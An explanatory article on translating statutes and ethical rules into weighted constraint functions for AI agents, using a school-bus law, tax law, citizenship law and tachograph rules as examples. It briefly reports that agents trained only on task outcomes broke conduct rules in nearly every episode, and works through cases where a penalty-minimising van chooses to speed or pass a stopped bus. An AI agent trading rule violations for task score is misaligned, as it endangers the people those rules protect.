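# Encoding laws and rules as weighted constraints for AI agents

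## What does it mean to turn a law into a weighted constraint?

A weighted constraint is a legal or ethical rule written as a function that a computer can evaluate, with a number for how strictly the rule binds. Researchers have proposed using such constraints to make AI agents lawful. An agent is a program that picks its own actions in pursuit of a goal, whether it drives a car, places phone calls or runs commands on a server. Its designers translate the relevant statutes, guidelines and ethical rules into functions, attach the numbers, and have the agent work while keeping the total of its violations low. These rules are all *norms*, a term for anything that settles what someone must, must not or may do. *Encoding* means both the translation of a norm into a form that a computer can evaluate and the result of that translation.

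### The task score and the penalty

Without norms, such an agent settles on whichever *strategy*, or rule for choosing actions, earns the most reward, the machine-learning term for its task score. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) gives a simple example in which an agent has to reach a point B. It receives a positive reward at B, −100 at any obstacle and 0 everywhere else. These rewards don't account for the law, so an agent that reached B by crossing a pedestrian zone at 70 mph would score as well as one that kept to the road, provided it hit nothing.

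In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) trained language-model agents on system-administration and customer-service tasks that came with rules of conduct, such as not repeating a request that had just been refused. Breaking the rules did not affect whether a task counted as solved. Agents trained only on outcomes learned the tasks but broke the rules in nearly every episode.

A *constraint function* takes an agent's action and the circumstances, and returns 0 if the agent respects the norm or a positive number if the agent violates it. The simplest functions return 1 for any violation, as in *Multi-Agent AI Architecture for Regulated Insurers* (2026), which models insurance companies under European solvency rules. Others return higher numbers for worse violations. *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (Tummala and Inclezan, 2025) simulates a self-driving car in a small grid of streets. On roads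 with a limit below 55 mph, the car gets no penalty points for going up to 5 mph over the limit, 1 point for more than 5 but less than 10 mph over, 2 points for 10 to 19, and 3 points for 20 or more.

The *strictness weight* is the number that multiplies a violation before all the violations go into one total. That total is the *weighted-sum penalty*, and the agent subtracts it from the task score:

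$$\text{total} = \text{task score} - \sum_i w_i \, v_i$$

Here $v_i$ is the size of the violation of norm $i$ and $w_i$ is that norm's strictness weight. The agent looks for the strategy with the highest total.

The formula needs both the outcome reward and the penalty. When Li and Shi trained agents on the penalty alone, task success fell to zero in every run, because an agent can avoid breaking rules by doing nothing. When they restored the outcome reward and added a credit for the compliant action and a few scripted demonstrations, violations dropped to near zero and task success stayed high.

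### A delivery van with two norms

For example, a self-driving delivery van might have to obey a speed limit and stop for any school bus that is letting children on or off. Its task score depends on how many parcels it delivers on time. It can choose between two routes, neither of which has a school bus. Route X earns 20, but the van has to speed to stay on schedule, which is a violation of size 2. Route Y earns 15 with no violation.

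Suppose the speed limit has a strictness weight of 3. Route X is worth 20 − 3 × 2 = 14 and route Y is worth 15, so the van takes Y. With a weight of 2, route X is worth 20 − 2 × 2 = 16, so the van takes X and speeds. The choice switches at a weight of 2.5, where the penalty for a violation of size 2 equals route X's extra 5 points of task score.

The weight therefore sets how much of its other goals an agent will give up to avoid a violation. The insurance model describes its multipliers this way, as the expected utility a firm would gain if the constraint were relaxed slightly. Designers can also adjust the weight. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026) sweeps an ethics weight over five values from 0.1 to 10. This traces a curve of task reward against violations, on which someone still has to choose a point.

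The school-bus half of the example is a current problem. On 9 November 2026 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened a query into 2,895 robotaxis run by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving unit, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The cars had been passing school buses whose red lights were flashing. Waymo had recalled its software over this in December 2025 and said the fix was on every affected car by mid-November of that year. Most of the incidents happened after that. In Austin, Texas, the school district documented 19 violations, including one by a car that stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing.

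### Hard and soft constraints

Few people would want the van to pass a stopped school bus whenever the benefit outweighs a penalty. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a design for controlling AI agents in regulated businesses, separates *hard constraints*, which no strategy may violate, from *soft constraints*, which an agent may violate for a declared penalty. If the duty to stop for a school bus is hard and the speed limit is soft, the van discards every option that breaks the school-bus duty before comparing totals, but it still considers speeding, with a penalty. The designer chooses which constraints are hard. The speed limit is as much a law as the duty to stop for a school bus, so a designer who makes it soft has decided that the van may sometimes break the law.

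*Tree Projections and Constraint Optimization Problems* (2017) points out that a hard constraint can be expressed as a soft one with an infinite weight. A very large finite weight is different because it still lets an agent risk a violation when the risk is small enough. In an example from Besanson, an agent can play safe and earn 0, or take a gamble that nearly always pays off but occasionally ends in a violation. Suppose the payoff is 10 and the penalty is 1,000. If the risk of violation is one in 200, the gamble is worth 0.995 × 10 − 0.005 × 1,000 = 4.95 on average, so the agent gambles. It does the same at any risk below about 1 percent. Raising the penalty to a million lowers that threshold to about 0.001 percent, but not to zero.

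If the designer knows the level of risk in advance, some finite penalty is large enough to rule out the gamble in the example. But no single finite penalty rules it out at every level of risk, and designers seldom know the risks beforehand. Besanson adds the practical objection that as penalties grow towards infinity, the numbers the agent learns from become unmanageable.

Hard constraints also have a drawback, because they leave fewer options. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) treats legal limits on a data centre's carbon and water use as hard, even though this may leave no way to run the work in extreme conditions. Similarly, a van that must never pass a school bus with flashing lights would be stuck if the bus broke down with its lights still on.

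A *priority ordering*, also called a lexicographic ordering, is one option between a weighted sum and a ban. It ranks aims instead of combining them into one score. In ordinary driving, Tummala and Inclezan's car first minimises its total penalty points and only then its travel time, so no saving of time makes up for a single point. In an emergency, it does the reverse. On one test trip, the emergency plan took 30 units of time and collected 15 points, including three for driving past a "Do not enter" sign, while the ordinary plan took 67 units and collected none. A weighted sum would have favoured the ordinary plan only if each point counted for more than about 2.5 units of time.

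Tummala and Inclezan thought a ranking was too weak for norms about school buses and pedestrians, because an emergency would override it. They suggested giving violations of those norms a conspicuous penalty, such as 50 points, and adding a separate rule that rejects any plan containing that penalty. They would let the people in charge lift the rule when every option harms somebody.

### What a norm asks for, and how exactly

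An agent violates a prohibition by doing what it forbids and an obligation by failing to do what it requires. An agent cannot violate a permission, so a constraint function for one would return 0 whatever the agent did. In Tummala and Inclezan's traffic code, for example, the norm that lets the car proceed on a green light carries no penalty. Whether a rule is an obligation or a prohibition depends partly on its wording. "Stop for the bus" is an obligation to act, but Tummala and Inclezan write the same duty as an obligation not to move while the bus is stopped, which is in effect a prohibition.

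Norms also differ in how much they leave to judgment. A *rule*, such as a speed limit of 60 miles per hour, states in advance what is forbidden, while a *standard*, such as "drive reasonably", leaves that to be decided in each case. The function for a speed limit compares the car's speed with the limit. A function for reasonable driving has to account for rain, visibility, parked cars and children on the pavement, and someone has to decide how much weight each gets. A programmer who writes "no more than 40 mph in heavy rain" has replaced the standard with their own rule, which no legislature approved.

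### Where the idea comes from

Attempts to put statutes into formal logic go back to 1924, according to *Catala* (2021), which presents a programming language for legislation. In 1977, L. Thorne McCarty's TAXMAN system reasoned about tax law by computer (*Confidently Wrong*, 2026). *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) turned much of a citizenship statute into executable code. In 1989 Kowalski, one of that team, moved from logic to constraints in *The Treatment of Negation in Logic Programs for Representing Legislation*. He argued that a statutory prohibition can work like an integrity constraint in a database, a sentence that must remain true whatever else changes, and he left open whether obligations can too. Industry never took up this work, as *Catala* notes, but since 2020 New Zealand, France and Germany have backed "Rules as Code" programmes,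 which encode legislation while officials are still drafting it.

The weights come from a separate field, optimisation. *Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems and Applications* (2016) traces them to Shapiro and Haralick's 1981 work on problems in which no solution can satisfy every constraint. Each constraint received a cost, and the best solution was the one with the lowest total. The newest part is the idea of aligning AI systems through law, which Nay proposed in 2022 and O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2025. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys that field.

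Kolt and colleagues are drawn to law for its public legitimacy. AI companies mostly train their models to follow the companies' own guidelines, often written in private. In a democracy, laws ideally come from open procedures that the people bound by those laws accept. Kolt and colleagues call compliance with law only a "lower bound" on good behaviour, to which other alignment methods can add.

A checkable function is useful because people can test it. Sergot and colleagues pointed out that officials can run an encoded statute on test cases before it comes into force, an idea they credit to Layman Allen in 1957. Besanson shows that auditors with a finite list of constraints and a log of the agent's actions can use a short program to determine whether the required checks took place and whether the system responded to each violation as its designers had specified. They don't need access to the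 AI model. But the audit compares the agent with the encoding, which may be wrong. If a function omits some class of harmful actions, Besanson writes, the result is a system "auditable against the wrong specification".

### What can go wrong

An agent can follow the formula exactly and still break the law if the function, the weight or the method of combining violations is wrong.

The constraint function may fail to match the norm. The American regulator says Waymo's defect could let cars pass a school bus after first slowing or stopping, and it is still investigating what caused the incidents. A function that checks only whether the van halted near the bus would return 0 for a van that halts for one second and then drives past the children. Raising the strictness weight would not help, because any weight times 0 is 0. A function that checks whether the van moves while the bus is stopped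 would catch this violation.

The weight may be wrong even when the constraint function is right, and it can become wrong without anyone changing it. In the two-route example, the speed limit has weight 3 and the van takes route Y. If the delivery company then doubles the points for every parcel, route X earns 40 and route Y earns 30. The law, the constraint function and the weight haven't changed, so the penalty is still 6. Route X is now worth 34 after the penalty, more than route Y's 30, so the van takes route X and speeds.

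Adding up violations can lead to bad choices even when the functions are good and the weights are carefully chosen. Suppose the school-bus duty is a soft constraint with weight 50, and passing a bus counts as a violation of size 1. The van can complete its round for the same task score either by committing nine speeding violations of size 2, with a penalty of 6 each and 54 in total, or by driving past one stopped school bus, with a penalty of 50. It passes the bus because that penalty is lower. Raising the weight to 100 doesn't fix the problem, because the van would still pass the bus if the alternative were seventeen such speeding violations.

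## How is a legal text translated into a function a machine can check?

Whoever translates the law, here called the encoder, takes the legal text apart before writing any code. The encoder identifies whom the text binds and whether it is an obligation, a prohibition or a permission. The encoder also notes the conditions under which it applies, its exceptions, how long it applies, and which of its words the law defines elsewhere. This helps avoid a function that misses half of the norm, such as one that returns 0 for a van that halts for one second and then drives past the children. The encoder then ties each legal term to something the agent can observe, writes the test, and decides whether a violation is yes-or-no or a matter of degree.

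### The parts of a school-bus law

All 50 US states require drivers to stop for a stationary school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), as reported in CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*. The Texas version is Section 545.066 of the Texas Legislature's *Transportation Code*. It applies to any "operator" on a highway who approaches, from either direction, a school bus that has stopped to pick up or drop off a student. If the bus is showing its visual signal, the operator must stop before reaching it. The operator may not proceed until the bus moves, the bus driver signals the operator to proceed, or the visual signal ends.

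The Texas section contains an obligation to stop and a prohibition on proceeding, and any one of three events lifts the prohibition. Under the Hawaii Legislature's *Overtaking and passing school bus*, a driver must wait until both the bus resumes motion and its signals are off, so a function written for Texas would let a van proceed too early in Hawaii.

A later subsection lists the exceptions. On a highway with separate roadways, an operator need not stop for a bus on the other roadway. On a controlled-access highway, an operator need not stop for a bus in a loading zone where pedestrians may not cross. Further down, the law narrows the first exception by specifying that a left-turn lane alone does not make two roadways separate.

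Other rules have to be drawn from more than one text. *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, by Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, combines the German road traffic regulations with the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic and court decisions, because the national law alone was not detailed enough.

### Norms that create categories

A driverless van raises an awkward question about Section 545.066, which is who the operator is. Another section of the Texas code answers it. When an automated driving system is engaged, the system itself is the operator, including for the purpose of assessing compliance with traffic law. (Any citation goes to the vehicle's owner or to the company that holds the permit.)

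That provision creates a category by defining what counts as an operator, so nobody can violate it. Legal theorists call such provisions constitutive norms. An encoder gives them no strictness weight and writes them as definitions that return true or false. These definitions have to come first because the constraint functions use their results. Without the definition of an operator, a program could find no operator in an empty van. No duty addressed to operators would then apply, and the program would report perfect compliance.

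In the Texas traffic chapter, the category "school bus" includes a "multifunction school activity bus". The Texas Legislature's *Tex. Transp. Code Section 541.201* defines this as a vehicle built to the federal school-bus standards, except those on flashing red lights and stop arms. A programmer who identified school buses by their lights would therefore miss some of them. It would also be wrong to make the van stop for every stationary school bus, because the duty to stop depends on the bus's signal.

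### From legal terms to measurements

Traffic law uses phrases like "safe distance", while a vehicle's computer works with positions, speeds and accelerations. In *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues (2017) translate such rules into measurements in two stages. They first write down a rule's logical structure with its terms left abstract, and then define each term by measurements. They verify the second stage with Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Because the stages are separate, a lawyer can review the logical structure without knowing anything about sensors.

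For the school-bus duty, the second stage involves several choices that the Texas text leaves to the encoder.

A programmer has to decide what counts as stopping. The Texas Legislature's *Tex. Transp. Code Section 541.401* defines "stop", when required, as "completely cease movement", and the New York State Senate's *Stop* has nearly the same wording. Neither definition includes a minimum duration or a tolerance for speed. Because a noisy speed sensor may not read exactly zero when a vehicle is still, the programmer needs some threshold, such as below 0.2 mph for half a second. The speed threshold must be low. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes the first known event behind Waymo's 2025 recall, in which a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then carried on. A function with a 5 mph tolerance would have counted that as a stop.

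How far from the bus a driver must stop also varies from place to place. Texas requires only a stop "before reaching" the bus, and California, in the text on FindLaw, a stop "immediately before passing". Hawaii requires at least 20 feet, as does Maryland, where drivers measure from the rear or the front of the bus depending on their approach, according to Pocket Law's *Overtaking and passing school vehicle*. In the traffic code of San Ildefonso Pueblo in New Mexico, *Overtaking and Passing School Bus* sets the minimum at 10 feet. A van that stops 12 feet away therefore complies in the pueblo but not in Hawaii. In Texas, stopping one foot away would satisfy the wording, so an encoder who requires a larger gap there is adding a rule that the statute doesn't contain.

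Texas defines how long the van must wait by events instead of seconds, which a computer can check if it can detect those events. Waymo's cars had trouble with the duty to wait. The recall report describes cars that had stopped, or were stopping, and then set off before the signal ended. While the car was yielding to a bus, the software sometimes classified it as being in the way of that bus or another priority vehicle, and moved it to clear the road.

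The duty covers only a bus that has stopped to pick up or drop off a student, and a van can't detect why a bus has stopped. The obvious substitute is to treat any stationary school bus with flashing lights as one that has stopped for students. This test is broader than the statute, which on its face doesn't cover a bus that has broken down with its lights on. The encoder has to decide whether a workable test justifies occasionally stranding a van behind such a bus.

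Even a perfect formula can give the wrong result if its inputs are wrong. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (National Transportation Safety Board, 2026) describes a case from January 2026. An empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was loading children on the other side of the street. The car's system sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The question corresponds almost exactly to a condition in the statute, so any correct encoding would have found no duty to stop with "No" as the input. The street also had a left-turn lane but no divider, so a map that treated the turn lane as a divider would have wrongly exempted the car.

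### Writing the test in temporal logic

A duty to stop and then wait specifies an order of events. Researchers mostly express such duties in temporal logic, which adds words such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) sets out a method for analysing traffic rules legally and writing them in linear temporal logic, the basic form. *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff) does the same kind of work for German intersections and finds the national rules too ambiguous to apply until they are made concrete. *Semantic Consistency and Correctness Verification of Digital Traffic Rules* notes that metric temporal logic, which adds clock time ("within three seconds"), is useful for behaviour over a particular period. Signal temporal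 logic adds measured quantities such as speed and distance.

The Texas duty needs these terms:

| Name | Legal idea | Test |
|---|---|---|
| bus | A school bus stopped for a student | Cameras show a stationary school bus that was ahead of the van when the encounter began |
| signal | The visual signal | Red lights are flashing |
| waved | The bus driver's permission | The driver has waved the van on since the lights came on |
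| exempt | Either of the two exceptions | The map shows separate roadways, or a loading zone of the kind the law exempts |
| distance | Reaching the bus | Feet from the van's front bumper to the nearer end of the bus, negative once the van is past that point |
| halted | Stopping | Speed has stayed below 0.2 mph for half a second |

The duty is in force whenever this combination is true, where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not":

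$$\text{duty} = \text{bus} \wedge \text{signal} \wedge \neg\,\text{waved} \wedge \neg\,\text{exempt}$$

The combination turns false when the bus moves off, the lights stop or the driver waves, and any of these events releases the van. Two formulas then express what the van must do. In them, **G** means "always", the arrow means "if … then" and **S** means "since". *Traffic-Rule-Compliant Trajectory Repair via Satisfiability Modulo Theories and Reachability Analysis* (2024), a paper on correcting planned routes that would break a traffic rule, also uses the "since" operator.

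$$\mathbf{G}\,(\text{duty} \rightarrow \text{distance} > 0)$$

$$\mathbf{G}\,((\text{duty}\ \mathbf{S}\ \text{halted}) \rightarrow \text{speed} < 0.2)$$

The first formula requires the van to stay short of the bus for as long as the duty is in force. This catches a van that never stops and one that stops for a second and then drives past. If the van has halted and the duty has remained in force since, the second formula requires it to stay still. This catches a van that halts 60 feet back and creeps forward to 10 feet while children are crossing. Whether that breaks the law depends on whether creeping counts as "proceeding", which the section doesn't define. An encoder who thinks creeping doesn't count would drop the second formula. The constraint function returns 0 if both formulas are true of the whole encounter and 1 if either is false.

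Small translation errors can make the function return the wrong result. The law applies to an operator who is "approaching" the bus. If this were coded in the natural way, as a check that the bus is ahead of the van, the duty would end when the van drew level with the bus, and the function would return 0 for a van that drove past without stopping. The table therefore fixes the bus's position at the start of the encounter. Another error comes from translating "may not proceed until" with the standard "until" operator, which is true only if the awaited event eventually happens. If a recording ended while the van was still waiting, the function would report a violation even though the van had done nothing wrong.

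At 30 mph a van needs roughly 40 feet to stop, even with hard braking. If the lights come on when the bus is 20 feet away, the first formula records a violation that no driver could have avoided. Section 545.066 has no exception for this. An encoder can add one by making the duty to stop apply only when the van still has room to brake, or can keep to the text and accept that the agent will sometimes incur an unavoidable penalty.

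### Yes-or-no or a matter of degree

Signal temporal logic can also measure how far a vehicle is from breaking a rule, a number called the formula's *robustness*. For example, Hawaii requires a driver to stop at least 20 feet from the bus. At any moment the robustness is the distance in feet minus 20, and for the whole encounter it is the lowest value reached. (In general, "always" and "and" take the lowest value, while "eventually" and "or" take the highest.) *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024), which estimates how often simulated vehicles break traffic rules, explains that a large positive number means the vehicle complied comfortably, a number near zero means it was on the boundary, and a negative number means it broke the rule.

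If $\rho$ is the robustness, the constraint function is

$$v = \max(0, -\rho)$$

A van that stops 26 feet from the bus has a robustness of 6, so the function returns 0. At 17 feet the robustness is −3 and the function returns 3. This gives a learning agent more information than the label "violated" would, because it distinguishes a stop at 17 feet, which is nearly far enough, from one at 5 feet, which is not.

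Because "always" keeps only the worst moment, the measure doesn't account for how long a violation lasts. A van that does 70 mph in a 60 mph zone for one second gets the same score as one that does it for an hour. The two Texas formulas also measure violations in different units, feet and miles per hour, so taking the lower of the two numbers makes no sense until someone decides how many feet are as bad as one mile per hour.

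For the Texas duty, grading violations by distance is misleading. If a van drives past the bus and is 500 feet down the road when the lights go off, its violation measures 500. If the lights had gone off sooner, the violation would have measured less, even though the pass and the danger to the children were the same. The statute raises the punishment for repeat offenders and for drivers who cause serious injury, but it does not consider distance. A yes-or-no function therefore suits this duty better, while a graded one suits speed limits and minimum gaps.

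Each rule can also stay yes-or-no while the total varies. *ScenicRules* (2026), a set of tests for self-driving software, adds up the weights of the broken rules. A car that has a collision (weight 8) and passes with too little clearance on its right (weight 1) gets an error value of 9.

### Logic programs, for questions of status

Temporal logic is less useful for law that settles what someone *is*. The British Nationality Act 1981 mostly defines who is a citizen, and Sergot and colleagues wrote it in Prolog, a programming language whose programs consist of rules of the form "A if B and C". The Act's first provision makes a person born in the United Kingdom a citizen if either parent is a citizen or settled there at the time. In simplified notation it becomes:

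```
citizen(X) if   born_in_UK(X)
           and  birth_date(X, D)
           and  D is not before 1 January 1983
           and  parent(P, X)
           and  citizen_or_settled(P, D)
```

To find out whether Peter is a citizen, the program works backwards. It looks for a rule that concludes he is, then tries to establish each of the rule's conditions from other rules, stored facts or the user's answers to questions. It can then print the chain of rules it used, which makes the answer easy to check.

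The encoders often had to revise rules they had already written when they reached later sections of the Act. One provision depends on which subsection made a person a citizen, so the conclusion that someone is a citizen had to record the subsection. Another lets a child become legitimate when its parents marry, so the condition of being a parent had to include a date. In the summer of 1983 a student, Fariba Sadri, translated about 50 of the Act's 73 pages in two months, without legal help. The complete program had about 500 rules.

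Exceptions rely on *negation as failure*, which treats a statement as false if every attempt to prove it fails. This works well when the law lists all the exceptions and the program has the facts, but it gave the wrong result for abandoned babies. The Act deems a newborn found abandoned in the country to have been born there to a qualifying parent, "unless the contrary is shown", so a baby whose parents are unknown should be a citizen. A program that uses negation as failure throughout can't prove that the parents qualify, so it concludes that they don't and refuses citizenship. Sergot's team got around this by having the program prompt the user directly for evidence that the parents don't qualify.

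A van with a dirty camera has the same problem. If the van can't prove that the red lights are flashing, negation as failure treats the signal as off, and the duty no longer applies. For each condition, an encoder has to choose what the agent should assume when it doesn't know whether the condition holds.

Logic programs can also express duties. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues, 2025) uses answer set programming, a relative of Prolog that finds the combinations of facts that are consistent with a set of rules. The paper writes an obligation as a constraint that rules out any combination in which the conditions hold but the required act is missing. Applied to the van's plans, this is a hard constraint, so any plan that violates the obligation is rejected. To make it soft, a designer would keep the plan and count a violation.

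Rules for office work can often be written as a function. *Multi-Agent Legal Verifier Systems for Data Transfer Planning* (Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and Satoh, 2025) encodes an article of Japan's privacy law for software that plans transfers of personal data. A transfer is compliant if it falls within the purpose the company stated, the person consented beforehand, or one of four exceptions applies. Otherwise it is non-compliant. The function takes only a few lines, but no sensor can tell whether a use of data is necessary for a purpose, so Nguyen and colleagues use a group of language models to make that judgment.

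### Catala, for taxes and benefits

Tax law tends to start with a general rule and follow it with exceptions, some of which rewrite earlier paragraphs. To show how its language handles this, *Catala* uses Section 121 of the US Internal Revenue Code, which covers profit from selling a home. The profit is tax-free if the seller owned the home and lived in it for at least two of the past five years. The next paragraph caps the tax-free amount at $250,000, and the one after that replaces the figure with $500,000 for some married couples.

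The encoder copies each paragraph of the law into the file and writes the code directly underneath, so a lawyer can compare the two. Before computing anything, the encoder has to list what the law takes for granted, such as the people involved, the periods when they owned the home and the periods when they lived there. Listing the periods of ownership and residence separately makes it explicit that they need not overlap. Catala has no built-in "year" because years vary in length. A tax regulation sets a year at 365 days for this purpose, so "two years" becomes 730 days.

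The $500,000 cap has the keyword "exception", which gives it priority over the general cap. If the encoder forgot the keyword, the program would stop with an error for any couple who qualified for both caps, which is much safer than applying one of them without warning.

A designer can turn a Catala program into a constraint function by comparing the amount of money it returns with what an agent does. Suppose an agent prepares a tax return for a qualifying single seller and treats the seller's entire $300,000 profit as tax-free. The program returns a limit of $250,000, so the violation is 50,000. It would be 0 for a couple with the same profit who qualified for the higher cap.

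In French government agencies, lawyers usually write a detailed specification in ordinary language, and programmers work from that, often without looking at the statute again. The specification tends to be ambiguous, and the two sides spend hours on the phone. Catala's developers have a lawyer and a programmer work together on the same file. This is slow, and four two-hour sessions covered about 15 percent of Section 121. But they encoded all of France's family benefits, which rest on 27 articles of the social security code and several executive orders, in about 1,500 lines including the legal text. While doing so, they found an error in existing benefits software.

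### Guidelines and ethical rules

A statute has official wording, definitions, amendment dates and courts that settle disputes about it. Guidelines are often looser. The Texas Department of Transportation's *School bus safety* has a list of advice for drivers that includes following school buses at a safe distance, staying alert for children and always stopping for flashing red lights. Stopping for the lights is a legal duty, with a fine of at least $500 for violations, while staying alert is just good advice, so an encoder has to work out which items are norms at all.

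The guidelines are also less detailed than the statute. The guideline on safe distance gives no test, while the Texas statute on following distance requires enough room to stop safely without hitting the vehicle in front, which a programmer can estimate from speed and braking power. "Stay alert" doesn't describe an action, so whoever encodes it for a self-driving van would have to replace it with something measurable, such as a lower speed near buses.

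Some guidelines are as precise as statutes. Sergot and colleagues suggested encoding airlines' refund rules and banks' rules on charges in the same way as legislation. The organisation owns the text of these rules, so if the encoding exposes a gap, an airline can quickly rewrite its refund rule. An encoder who finds a gap in a statute can only choose a reading and record the reason for it.

Ethical rules may have no agreed text to translate. Under the Texas school-bus section, a van may set off as soon as the red lights stop flashing, even if a child is still standing at the kerb. Most people would want the van to pull away slowly and leave a wide gap. To turn that into a constraint function, someone has to choose a speed and a distance, and neither the legislature nor a court has set them.

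## How faithful are the translations that people and language models produce?

Encoders who work separately can write very different functions for the same norm, even when the norm is a speed limit. In an experiment they presented in 2013, Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti gave 52 programmers the speed of a real car, recorded by a sensor over an hour-long commute. Working alone, each programmer wrote a program that counted the violations and issued mock tickets. The programs' output ranged from no tickets at all to one for every sensor reading above the limit, according to *Strict-ish liability?*, a post about the study on Oxford University's Practical Ethics blog.

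The programmers were computer science students at the US military academy at West Point. They had no legal training and two weeks for the task. One group had to apply the letter of the law and another its intent, a contrast also described in Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013). According to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), the remaining group received a written specification that a computer scientist and an attorney had checked, and the researchers also explained it aloud. The spread in tickets therefore reflects both how differently the students read a speed limit and how differently the researchers had told them to read it.

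A speed limit leaves several points for a police officer to settle at the roadside. Officers usually tolerate 5 to 10 mph over the limit. On hills, the car in the experiment went over the limit even with cruise control set exactly at it, so a program with no tolerance would ticket a driver who was trying to comply. The students also had to decide whether a run of speeding readings was one offence or many.

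*Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) points out that a program needs all such decisions made in advance. Red-light cameras, for example, often allow a grace period of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds, and someone had to choose that number. The speed function for a delivery van needs a tolerance too. If it is zero, the van is penalized for tiny excesses on downhill stretches, but if it is 10 mph, the van can drive up to 10 mph over the limit all day without penalty.

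### Lawyers encoding the same statute

Translations differ even when the translators have legal training. In *Encoding legislation* (Witt, Huggins and colleagues, 2023), three legally trained research assistants encoded parts of Australia's Copyright Act over two weeks in late 2020. They used Turnip, a programming language with built-in operators for obligations, permissions, prohibitions and exemptions. In the first week, each worked alone for up to seven and a half hours on exceptions to copyright infringement, such as parody and news reporting. They began the second week by agreeing on a shared list of key terms in a two-hour meeting, then worked alone again on the provisions that define copyright and its infringement.

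Witt and colleagues wrote a program that compared the results as strings of text. The similarity of two coders is the number of terms (or rules) they share, divided by the average number they wrote. The researchers then tidied the tense, spelling conventions and structure of the code by hand and repeated the comparison.

| Average similarity between coders | Week 1 | Week 2, after agreeing on terms |
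|---|---|---|
| Terms, as written | 4.27% | 57.64% |
| Terms, after tidying | 39.62% | 84.86% |
| Rules, as written | 0% | 1.01% |
| Rules, after tidying | 16.85% | 38.72% |

The rise from 4.27 to 57.64 percent is in the similarity of terms, although the article's introduction describes it as a rise in the similarity of "encoded rules". Agreement on whole rules stayed below 40 percent even after the meeting and the tidying. Because there were only three coders and the provisions differed each week, we can't tell from the experiment how much such a meeting usually helps.

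The coders also disagreed less than the low scores suggest, because differently worded code can give the same answers. One coder used a single term for "research or study" where another used eight. A better example comes from the exclusive right to rent out sound recordings of a literary work "other than a computer program". One coder wrote a single rule, with the condition that the work is not a computer program. Another wrote a general rule, an exception for computer programs, and a line giving the exception priority.

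If the facts include whether the work is a computer program, both versions grant the right in the same cases. If that fact is missing, they can give different results. The single rule doesn't grant the right because one of its conditions is unproven, while the general rule grants it unless someone establishes the exception. Running both encodings on the same list of cases would distinguish this difference from a harmless one, which comparing strings can't do.

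A high similarity score wouldn't prove that the code was right, since three people can agree on the same misreading at a meeting. Witt and colleagues therefore added a separate legal review, which compares the encoding with the statute's text, context and purpose and with court decisions. The review resolved many of the difficulties, but not those that depend on facts nobody knows yet. Only the courts can settle what an Australian statute means, so Witt and colleagues don't claim to have measured how accurate the encodings were.

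They do recommend that every team include experts in the relevant area of law, in statutory interpretation and in programming. Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024), in *Code-ifying the Law*, tested a modest version of that advice. They asked 15 teams to turn an excerpt from the US Bankruptcy Code into a tool that shows users how the law applies to their circumstances. Nine teams consisted of one or two computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with a senior law student.

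The tools built by teams that included a law student still mostly gave incorrect legal advice and made the law harsher than it is. The participants didn't notice the errors, and the computer scientists in particular were too confident in what they had built. Escher and colleagues attribute much of this to training. Computer scientists learn to reason strictly within a set of rules, while lawyers learn to weigh a rule's purpose and consequences, and the pairs had no good way to combine the two.

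These were students on a short assignment, and the researchers deliberately chose a statute with some vague parts. An experienced team would probably do better, especially if its lawyer and programmer worked together throughout, as lawyers and programmers using Catala do. But Escher and colleagues point out that many real legal tools also come from people with short deadlines and no interdisciplinary training.

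### A law that software was always going to apply

The European Union's Regulation 561/2006 should be a much easier case than copyright or bankruptcy law, which were written for people. It limits how long truck and bus drivers may drive and sets minimum rest periods, and a device in the vehicle called a tachograph records the driver's activity. *Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles* (2025) describes Article 6.1, which limits daily driving time, as a provision meant to be computed by a tachograph. Two months of records cover 87,840 minutes, and Müller and Joosten (2023), in *Model-checking in the Foundations of Algorithmic Law and the Case of Regulation 561*, conclude that only an algorithm can judge whether they are legal.

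Jespersen, Borges and colleagues (2018), in *When logic lays down the law*, found the regulation so unclear that programmers end up deciding what is legal. The regulation never defines "period", although it uses the word for both a stretch of time and an amount of time. It defines a week as Monday to Sunday, but some provisions seem to require "week" to mean any seven consecutive days.

The regulation also has gaps. A driver who takes a shortened weekly rest must make up the missing hours before the end of the third week after it. The regulation sets no earliest date for the extra rest, so a function that followed the text literally would accept rest taken three years before. Almost any programmer would add one, but would have to decide whether a driver who expects a busy week may rest in advance.

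The rule on rests that span two weeks is worse. Such a rest may count for either week but not both. Suppose a driver has no weekly rest until Sunday at midday, and then rests until the following Saturday. That rest has to count for the first week, so the driver gets a fine for having no weekly rest in the second, despite resting for nearly all of it.

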